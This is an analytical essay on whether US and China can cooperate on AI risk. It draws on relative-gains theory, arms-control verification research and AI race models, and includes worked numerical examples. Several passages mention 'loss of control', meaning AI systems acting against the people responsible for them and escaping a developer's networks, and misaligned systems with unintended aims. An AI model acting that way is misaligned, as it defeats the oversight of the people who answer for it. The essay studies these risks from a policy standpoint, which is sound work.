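# Whether AI risk can be separated from US–China rivalry

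## Why AI is harder to set apart from rivalry than climate or smallpox

The United States and China train nearly all of the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both governments want those models for economic growth and for their armed forces, and officials in both countries warn that AI could cause disasters that no single country could contain. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Some analysts think the two countries can work together on AI safety while competing over everything else, much as American and Soviet doctors fought smallpox together during the Cold War. Others think AI is different, because limiting the danger also means limiting the models both countries want.

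Two dangers come up most often. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. Misuse means deliberate harm, above all by criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors, such as a small group using an AI model to help design a pathogen. A government that wants to lower these risks may have to accept restraint, a limit on building or using a capability it could otherwise have. It might delay a new model or keep AI out of certain military decisions. It then worries about the capability balance, which is how far one country is ahead of the other in AI and in the military and economic power that AI gives.

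A state can judge an agreement by its absolute gains, meaning whether it ends up better off than before, or by its relative gains, meaning whether it gains more or less than its rival. Suppose a safety agreement is worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China on some common scale. Both are better off, but an American official who expects China to turn the extra 5 into military power may still refuse to sign.

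### The claim and the reply

The strongest form of the claim that AI risk cannot be separated from the rivalry is that AI improves weapons, intelligence work, science and industry all at once, so any limit on its progress means giving up national power. A rival that cheats, or that had less to give up, comes out ahead. One writer argued in Small Wars Journal (2026) that any American slowdown could let China overtake the United States in a short time, and invoked the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. On this argument, both governments can sincerely fear a runaway AI system and still refuse a limit, because they would be accepting a certain loss of position to prevent an accident that might never happen.

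The reply is that some AI dangers threaten both countries, whichever one leads. A pathogen infects people in the leading country as readily as people in the other, and an AI system that has escaped its developer's control need not stay within one country's networks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, made this case in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), citing terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure or for new bioweapons and, further ahead, a powerful system with aims its creators never intended. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun Chenghao proposed that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The reply does not depend on goodwill,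 because even a government that wants to beat its rival is safer if the rival's laboratories are careful.

Each side can agree with most of what the other says. Someone who accepts the first argument can agree that an engineered plague would hurt everybody, and someone who accepts the second can agree that AI is a source of power. They disagree about the remedy. Even when a danger is shared, there may be no way to reduce it without changing the two countries' relative positions.

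### Two senses of "separable"

A measure is separable in effect if it does not change the balance of capabilities between the US and China. It is separable in politics if the two governments can handle it without first settling their disputes over chips, tariffs or Taiwan.

A measure can be hard to agree on even when it barely affects the balance between the two countries. Human control over nuclear launch requires neither country to give up much that it wants, and Sullivan remarked that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who favoured the alternative. Yet the simple joint statement of 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials, by his account, are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so agreement would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. Conversely, governments may accept a measure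 that shifts the balance a little if the danger looks large enough.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that officials first ask whether a cooperative proposal gives the other side an advantage. In her view, the two governments understand the risks well enough but don't trust each other to act with restraint. She adds that the problem is made worse because Western security officials tend to think rules and transparency build trust over time, whereas Chinese officials more often want trust before they cooperate. She proposes modest measures to make miscalculation less likely, without expecting wider trust: exchanges of information about AI accidents, basic safety principles for high-risk uses, and channels for use in a crisis.

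American officials link AI safety to the rivalry in a different way. In a May interview with CNBC (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a misuse risk they share. He also said that the United States could have such talks "because we are in the lead", and that he did not think they would be happening if China were equally far ahead. On this account, American superiority makes the safety talks possible, so an agreement that eroded it would also undermine the talks.

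### How much power is at stake

Computing power, or compute, is the ingredient of AI that outsiders can measure best. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, put the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China held about 18% of the chips by number but a smaller share of computing power, because many of its chips were weaker models.

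The gap may be hard to close. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Smuggled chips partly make up for the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. No third country comes close to either power. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg used Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier, or leading-edge, models.

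The United States also appears to spend far more on AI than China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a market-news site, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. It also cited Goldman Sachs estimates that put 2026 capital spending at about $764 billion in the United States and $102 billion in China. The investment figures probably overstate the difference because they leave out Chinese state funding.

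The US lead in model capabilities is much narrower than its lead in compute. In April 2026, Bessent put it at three to six months, as reported in the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, though he dismissed the idea that China was catching up fast.

Given these numbers, identical rules would affect the two countries differently. If both capped the compute a developer may use in one training run, American firms would lose much of the benefit of their seven-to-one advantage, while Chinese firms would lose far less. If both froze their best models at today's level, Chinese officials could fairly describe that as an agreement to stay second. If the United States alone paused for six months, it would lose its whole lead, by Bessent's estimate. Even a measure against misuse can favor one side. A ban on publishing model weights (the files that let anyone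 run a model) would keep them from terrorists, but it would probably hurt Chinese developers more than American ones, because open release has been one of their main ways to win users abroad.

Leaders in both countries describe AI in terms that match these stakes. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". In The Wall Street Journal's April interview *Scott Bessent: Donald Trump's Economic Engineer* (2026), Bessent said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." He expected AI to define daily life within "a year, maybe 18 months". Xi told officials in January 2026 that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the Industrial Revolution, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). He asked for faster progress in home-grown technology but warned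 provinces not to rush in blindly. In a 2025 speech to the Politburo, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he described AI as a strategic technology leading a new industrial transformation.

Sullivan noted that the US and Chinese armed forces are both adopting AI in ways that shorten the time for decisions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued a memorandum to speed up military use of AI. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, over the terms on which it could use them. It declared the company a threat to the US supply chain, under a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. A court later blocked a ban on government use of the models. A government that treats one of its own leading developers this way is unlikely to accept limits from Beijing readily. Official Chinese statements are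 more general. In his New Year speech at the end of 2025, Xi celebrated advances in AI and chips alongside rising economic, technological and defence strength (Fortune, 2025).

Fear also makes AI harder to separate from the rivalry. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Beijing believes falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's return as a great power. The newspaper found that this fear, and a similar one in the United States, were pushing leaders to set aside concerns about dangerous models.

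Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the winner-takes-all view of the race is misleading because the two countries are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. If he is right, a limit on one kind of system would set a country back less than the slogans imply, since it could keep its strength elsewhere. Xi's statements also leave room for shared risk. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for better measures to "forestall loss of control". But in the same speech he complained about "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American technology controls.

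### When the danger is also the prize

Smallpox was easier to separate from rivalry because eradicating it weakened neither superpower. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, the United States later supplied money and staff, and the World Health Organization declared the disease gone in 1980. (The Soviet Union secretly kept the virus as a weapon, but the campaign did not require it to stop.) Climate change is harder to separate, since cutting emissions costs money and the United States and China compete to sell solar panels and batteries. But no government wants carbon dioxide for its own sake, so a country loses nothing if it gets the same energy with lower emissions.

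With AI, the same ability is often both valuable and dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos model, which it released to only a few chosen parties in April 2026, is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Bessent praised the model as a leap that would help keep America ahead of China. Days earlier, he and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, had called Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the cyber risk it might bring.

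Loss of control fits this pattern less well. Neither militaries nor companies want systems that disobey them or work against them, so in that respect an uncontrollable system is more like smallpox than like a missile. But precautions such as longer testing or a slower release take time, and a country with a lead of a few months has little time to spare.

### What Sullivan's comparison with nuclear arms adds

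Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for two rivals limiting something they both prize. Sullivan thinks the comparison has some merit, but he listed five ways in which AI differs:

- Verification is harder. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures. Counting algorithms is another matter, and finding out everything a given algorithm can do is harder still.
- Civilian and military uses overlap more. A fairly clear line runs between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience in policing it. The same AI model can speed up research and help to kill people.
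- States are not the only threat. Arms control dealt mainly with states threatening each other, while AI also brings threats from non-state groups and from misaligned systems, whose aims differ from those their makers intended.
- Private companies drive the work, at least in the United States, and they compete with one another. Governments therefore have to bring more parties into any arrangement.
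- Nobody knows how far or how fast AI will go. Some experts see a normal technology that will take decades to spread, and others expect superintelligence within a few years. Nuclear negotiators basically knew what they were dealing with.

Verification and dual use make AI risk harder to separate from rivalry. A government that cannot check its rival's compliance has to plan for cheating, and a rule on a general-purpose model affects commerce and science as well as weapons. The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is not quite as clear as Sullivan suggests, because the enrichment that produces reactor fuel can be continued to produce bomb material. But inspectors can measure enrichment, and they have no comparable way to measure what a model can do. Non-state threats and misaligned systems make AI risk easier to separate, because two states that fear a third party can agree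 on some measures without disarming towards each other.

The effects of a pause depend on how fast AI progresses, which is uncertain. If AI spreads slowly, a country loses little by pausing briefly, and the pause probably prevents little harm. But if superintelligence is a few years off, the same pause could lose a country its position, and could also avert a catastrophe. Officials who disagree about the pace will therefore disagree about how much a country gives up through restraint, even if they share the same fears. Sullivan concludes that competition makes diplomacy more necessary, though he also says he worked hard in office to keep the American lead.

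### The evidence

Theories of relative gains can help settle the dispute by specifying when worry about a rival's share of the gains blocks an agreement that would benefit both sides, but they cannot establish whether Washington and Beijing are in that position. Mathematical models of an AI race also include the size of the lead and the chance of an accident. They can show when restraint would make the leader lose its place or give a rival a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else), but the results depend on assumptions about payoffs that nobody can yet check.

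In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited a weapon at the centre of their rivalry. The treaty shows that such limits are possible, though not that they are likely. Military practice can reveal controls that commanders want for their own reasons, which a state could adopt without worrying about the other side's gain.

Studies of official language trace how governments came to treat AI as a security matter, but that language does not always predict what negotiators will accept. Experiments and surveys test directly whether a common threat makes rivals cooperate, but mostly on people who do not run governments, so past emergencies are a useful check on their results. The diplomatic record from 2024 to 2026 is the best evidence on separability in politics, because it shows what the two governments signed and refused. It is weaker evidence on separability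 in effect, which depends on who would lose what under each proposed measure.

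## When concern for relative power blocks cooperation: the theory

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, international relations scholars debated when concern for relative gains makes governments turn down an agreement that would benefit them. Realists hold that states must always watch the power of others because no higher authority protects them. Liberal institutionalists accepted much of this but thought that repeated dealings, monitoring and international organisations could still sustain cooperation. They saw cheating as the main obstacle. Joseph Grieco (1988) replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that they had misread realism. Even if nobody cheats, he argued, a state may stay out of an agreement because its partner would gain more from it.

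### Grieco's formula and a worked example

Grieco put the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from an agreement, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If k is zero, only the state's own gain matters. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher when an agreement affects security, when a state has been losing ground, and when gains in one field turn easily into power in others. AI affects security and spreads into many other fields, so k should be high between Washington and Beijing.

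Two hypothetical measures illustrate this. An incident channel, through which the two governments warn each other about AI accidents, is worth 2 to each. The gap is zero, so U = 2 for both, and both accept at any value of k. A limit on developing new models is worth 1 to the leader and 4 to the follower, which has less to give up. The leader's U is 1 − 3k, so it refuses once k exceeds 1/3. The follower's U is 4 + 3k. As the two governments care more about the gap, the follower wants the limit more and the leader wants it less.

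A state that would gain V while its rival gains a larger amount, W, refuses when k exceeds V/(W − V). An American official who rejects a gain of 10 because China would gain 15 must have a k above 2, which means the official cares more than twice as much about each point of the gap as about a point of American gain.

The follower could win the leader's consent by transferring points to it. At k = 1, a transfer of two-thirds of a point is enough. A transfer of 1.5 would satisfy a leader with any k, because each side would end up with 2.5. China might promise steadier supplies of rare-earth metals in return for an American limit on development, for example. But a safety measure that depends on a trade concession is no longer separable in politics.

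Concern for the gap also makes cheating more tempting, even when the agreement is equal. Suppose each country gets 3 a year if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheat gets 4 and the victim gets 1. If the victim then permanently ends the agreement, a government that ignores the gap (k = 0) will comply as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. At k = 1, the year of cheating is worth 7, because the government adds the three-point gap to its own 4, and it will comply only if it values next year's payoff at least four-fifths as much as this year's. A government that expects the AI contest to end within a couple of years will not put that much weight on the future. But a longer horizon also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms before signing.

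### What happens without an agreement

Robert Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted Grieco's realist premises but found him too pessimistic. One of his objections was that, at low values of k, Grieco's formula makes cooperation easier than his verbal argument implies. If a state gains 25 and its partner 60, the verbal argument implies that the state should refuse because of the gap of 35. But with k = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should join.

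Lieshout's more important objection was that Grieco left out the status quo. A state may hate that an ally would gain far more than it would from an alliance against a common enemy, Lieshout wrote, but it will still join if the alternative is its own destruction. This is close to the argument that loss of control of AI and its misuse give the United States and China a reason to cooperate.

A shared danger can make the leader more willing to accept the development limit. Suppose the figures of 1 and 4 left out safety, and that the limit would also cut by five percentage points the chance of a disaster costing each country 100. That adds 5 to both sides, for gains of 6 and 9. The gap is still 3, but the leader now refuses only if k is above 2, up from 1/3. A leader with k = 5 would want the limit to cut the chance of disaster by at least 14 points. A large enough shared danger can therefore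 outweigh the gap. Two officials with the same k can disagree about the limit because one of them thinks a disaster is more likely.

Lieshout also argued that a large difference in capabilities makes states less sensitive to gaps. It is unclear what this implies for AI, because the American lead is wide in computing power but narrow in model quality.

### Two rivals or many

Duncan Snidal (1991) found in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most when only two states are involved. If both care only about the gap between them, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no agreement can benefit both. With more states the problem weakens, because two states that both gain from a deal also gain relative to those outside it.

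A simplified version of his argument uses the same development limit. Suppose the leader compares its gain of 1 with the average gain of all other states. If the follower is the only other state, that average is 4. With one outsider who gains nothing, the average drops to 2, so the leader refuses only if k is above 1. With three such outsiders, the average equals the leader's gain of 1, so the leader accepts at any k.

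This is not much comfort for AI, because the United States and China each have only one serious rival. Safety also differs from the gains in this example because outsiders share in it. If a limit makes every country safer by 2 and the two countries that accept it lose 1 each, those two gain 1 on balance and everyone else gains 2. More outsiders would then make the leader's relative position worse. A related objection, in a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, is that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods when several states are involved, but the only support given there is the applicant's own master's dissertation. The objection matters only if some outsider is strong enough to catch up, and at present none is close.

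### Whether an advantage can become force

Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained why a state would care about the gap between its gains and its rival's. The states in his model care only about their own gains, but they can attack each other, and an advantage gained now improves a state's chances in a later war. A state will refuse an agreement that strengthens its rival too much if war would do little enough harm to be tempting, but the same state, with the same preferences, will sign if war would be very destructive. On this view, k depends on what the rival could do with its gains.

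In an invented example, the leader and the follower split a prize worth 20 equally and would have even chances in a war. The development limit raises the follower's chance of winning to 60%, so a war would now bring it 12 on average, minus its losses from fighting. If it would lose 5 by fighting, it expects only 7 from a war and leaves things as they are. The leader can then keep its gain of 1 from the limit and ignore the shift in power. If the follower would lose only 0.5, it expects 11.5 from a war, and the leader has to give up 1.5 of its own share to avoid one. That is more than the leader gains from the limit, so it refuses the limit.

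In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Miller recommends Powell for showing how badly scholars had posed the question of whether states seek absolute or relative gains. Miller's example is the border dispute between India and China. If India accepts the present line, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, so India takes a relative loss however much goodwill follows. When two countries divide a disputed good, a larger share for one always means a smaller share for the other. The same is true of a lead in AI, since one country can be ahead only if the other is behind, but both countries can become better protected from an escaped AI system at the same time.

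Powell's argument gives some grounds for optimism about the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and each would lose far more in a war than it could hope to gain, so a modest shift in AI capability should not matter much. But a country could use an advantage in AI short of war, for cyberattacks or for threats in a dispute over Taiwan. Some officials also believe that a big enough lead would be decisive, perhaps by making the other side's nuclear forces vulnerable. Anyone who believes that will see even a small gap as dangerous.

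### Telling defence from attack

How threatening a rival's gains are also depends on the technology. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) named two conditions that make it easier for states to protect themselves without frightening each other: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, can guard a border but cannot cross it. When both conditions hold, a state can make itself safer without alarming anyone. When neither does, every state has a reason to strike first and no way to show that its intentions are peaceful. If attack is stronger but the forces look different, states get at least some warning, because an aggressor has to buy offensive weapons. If defence is stronger but the forces look alike, states still alarm one another, though less acutely.

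AI does badly on the second condition. A model that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, helps its owner both repair its own systems and break into other people's. Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence in cyberspace, and the answer may change with each generation of models.

Some work on AI risk is plainly defensive, such as guarding model weights against theft or hardening a power grid. Research into keeping AI systems obedient is harder to classify. It lowers the risk of losing control of AI, but it also makes AI weapons more useful to an army because they follow orders more reliably.

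Jervis also described when states are likely to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation is more likely when states lose little by being cheated, gain little by cheating, and expect each other to cooperate. A channel for reporting incidents meets the first two conditions fairly well, because a country that receives a false report or none at all is not much worse off. But a country that pauses development while its rival secretly continues could lose a great deal.

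### The problem with inspections

Inspections can ease the fear of cheating, but they may also reveal information that helps the inspecting state win a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that this is why states seldom use them, even though rivals could in principle keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms. An agreement therefore works only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

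They built a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the watched state will comply if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that fails. S is the reward for compliance, which a side loses if it is caught cheating. G is the benefit of having the new weapon rather than being caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying. Monitoring can be imperfect, but it must be better when the temptation G is larger.

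For example, if λ is 0.2, S is 6 and c is 1, monitors must detect at least 38% of failed attempts when G is 20 and at least 79% when G is 30. Suppose any inspections able to detect more than 60% would also show the inspecting state where to strike. An agreement is then possible when G is 20, with monitoring between 38% and 60%, but impossible when G is 30, even though both governments would prefer it to an arms race and even if both act in good faith.

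Coe and Vaynman tested this on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

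Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed, without any inspections, to limit battleships, which take years to build and are almost impossible to hide. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

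Negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off, as they did in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. The final treaty relied on narrower access. At one Soviet factory, American inspectors used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

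For AI, a limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on what models can do. Large data centres use a lot of land and electricity, so a government could watch for them from outside, much as the British Admiralty kept track of foreign shipyards. But its estimate of a rival's computing power would be rough, as Epoch AI's wide range for the number of smuggled chips shows, and a treaty partner would want a more precise figure. Checking a model's abilities means running it and probably examining how its developer trained it. An inspector with that much access could learn the methods behind a rival's best systems, and one who copied the weights would have the system itself.

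Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better sensors or a more open society can ease the trade-off. A neutral body would have to convince both governments that the other could not infiltrate it, and the Iraqi case is a bad precedent. During the Cold War, the United States revealed more than the Soviet Union even without a treaty, so it had more reason to want inspections and Moscow had more reason to resist them. The same imbalance probably exists between the United States and China.

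### Where AI falls among earlier technologies

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked which technologies make this trade-off worst. Almost every technology with a military use also has a civilian one, so they compared technologies in two ways. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert it. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

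They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements, at first without inspections | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

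They call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the 1970s, when satellites took on many more military and commercial roles. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are also hard to tell apart, but governments could let inspectors into nuclear plants because inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft.

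Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. An outsider cannot easily tell a military AI system from a commercial one, because the difference may lie only in the code. Since AI is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy, a government that let inspectors study one system might expose many others. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control for AI to fail even after governments know more about what it can do. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, since states can often observe what a rival does with a system. But states could then respond only after the harm has occurred.

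The two theories differ on why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the missiles mattered more, because the superpowers had moved them into silos while civilian rockets still flew from open launch pads. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished the two on those grounds. If satellites made the agreements possible, better ways of monitoring chips and data centres could make agreements on AI possible too. If the change in the missiles was necessary, better monitoring may not be enough, because there is little sign that military and civilian AI are becoming more distinct.

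### What the theories predict for AI, and where they are weak

Together these theories predict that the United States and China can agree on measures that benefit them about equally and need little checking, such as warnings about accidents. A limit on AI development should be much harder to agree on, because it benefits the country that is behind more, cheating on it brings a large advantage, and checking it would expose secrets. Agreement should become easier if both governments come to fear a disaster more, or if they stop believing that a lead in AI could win a war.

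The pessimistic half of this prediction depends on what kind of limit the two countries are discussing. Distinguishability matters when an agreement bans military use and permits civilian use. Under a cap on all very large training runs, inspectors would not need to tell the two uses apart. Coe and Vaynman noticed a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been easier to check but would have meant giving up civilian cars and lorries. A cap on all very large training runs would likewise require both countries to give up commercial and scientific benefits along with military ones.

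Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is also less direct for AI than their conclusion suggests. Their 24 technologies exclude anything that only improves other weapons or serves as a component, such as microprocessors. Much of military AI fits that description, so they extrapolate their forecast for it from weapons such as drones and cyber tools. The dead zone contains only five technologies. States still agreed a treaty on one of them, biotechnology, though that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

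Concern for relative power does not always prevent agreements. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that states have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or make crises less dangerous, and that successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once. His main example is the 1972 ABM Treaty. On this view, two governments may sign the same agreement because each expects it to hurt the other more. Egel and Vaynman, writing in War on the Rocks (2021), found that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so hostility alone does not rule them out.

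The theories give conditions but not how often those conditions hold. Nobody has measured k for either government, and it is easy to argue in a circle by inferring a high k from a refusal and then using it to explain that refusal. The gains are also guesses. An American official might think a development limit is worth 1 to the United States and 4 to China because it erases a lead, while a Chinese official might reverse those values because it fixes China in second place. If k is above 1/3 for both governments, both will refuse, even if the limit would have benefited them equally.

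## What models of an AI race say about the cost of restraint

The relative-gains theorists mostly took the value of an agreement as given. In models of an AI race, that value depends on how much a country would gain by winning, how likely it is to win, and how likely the race is to end in disaster. Many of these models assume that the gain from winning is enormous.

### Why a lead of a few months can look decisive

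The largest possible prize is a decisive strategic advantage, or dominance over all rivals. The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom argued that an AI system able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence very quickly, and that whoever was ahead at that moment might never be caught.

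If one country is six months ahead and AI capability doubles once a year, its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI starts to speed up its own development and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. Bessent estimates the American lead at three to six months, which could therefore matter very little or be nearly decisive.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this belief became popular among American policymakers along with the beliefs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental work, was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Together, these beliefs suggested slowing China down by restricting its supply of chips.

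According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if progress were extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. The new systems would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate. According to an essay for the Lowy Institute, the advantage would probably not take effect quickly enough. Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind, just as other countries built the atomic bomb after the United States. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and the Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe throughout.

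### Racing to the precipice

A big enough prize can lead otherwise careful developers to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

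If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk.

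If every team knows every team's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up would not gain by cutting its own to overtake. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.2 takes a fifth of the possible precautions, and one ahead by 0.8 takes four-fifths. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk averaged over all leads is two-thirds, compared with one-half when no team knows any team's skill, including its own.

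The model gives some support to both sides of the American debate. Lower enmity makes everyone safer, which favours diplomacy, but a larger lead lets the winner be more careful, which favours chip controls. However, the teams in the model cannot agree to stop. The model also values a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at no more than 1, the full value of winning, so a disaster can never be worse than a rival's victory by more than 1. If a catastrophe would be far worse than coming second, governments have more reason to hold back than the model implies.

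### A worked game

Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth −50, a catastrophe is worth −200 to both, and mutual restraint is worth 10 to each. If both race, they are evenly matched. If only one races, it wins. Any race, even by one country, brings catastrophe with probability p. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
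|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | −50 − 150p |
| It races | 100 − 300p | 25 − 225p |

Once the risk p exceeds about 6.7%, both governments prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 10 to each, to a mutual race. Between 6.7% and 30%, however, a country still gets more than 10 by racing against a restrained rival, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and both race. Above 30%, each will hold back if it is sure that the other will.

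At p = 40%, each government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. At p = 50%, the threshold falls to about 38%. A government that expects its rival to race will race too, however high the risk, because one racer is as dangerous as two in this game, so holding back would guarantee defeat without reducing the risk.

If winning is worth 200 instead of 100, the two thresholds rise to about 24% and 47.5%. A government that believes winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage will therefore accept a higher risk of catastrophe than one that expects to gain less.

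If both governments feared losing as much as a catastrophe, they would prefer mutual restraint to an even race at any level of risk. The 30% threshold would not change, because a country that races alone does not lose. But at p = 40%, each government would now need to be 75% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

The two countries' preferences differ when their chances of winning are unequal. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a mutual race, it would prefer mutual restraint only if the risk p exceeded 22%, while China would prefer it at any level of risk.

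*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which one country starts ahead, and varies how much harm losing control of the technology would do. It assumes a 15% risk of this catastrophe in a race and none under a pause. These percentages are invented, so they don't measure the real danger. When the harm would be low, both countries race, especially when they are nearly level. When it would be very high, both pause. In some cases in between, each country will pause if it trusts the other to. In others, the leader pauses while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Pausing becomes more attractive if winning brings less power or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

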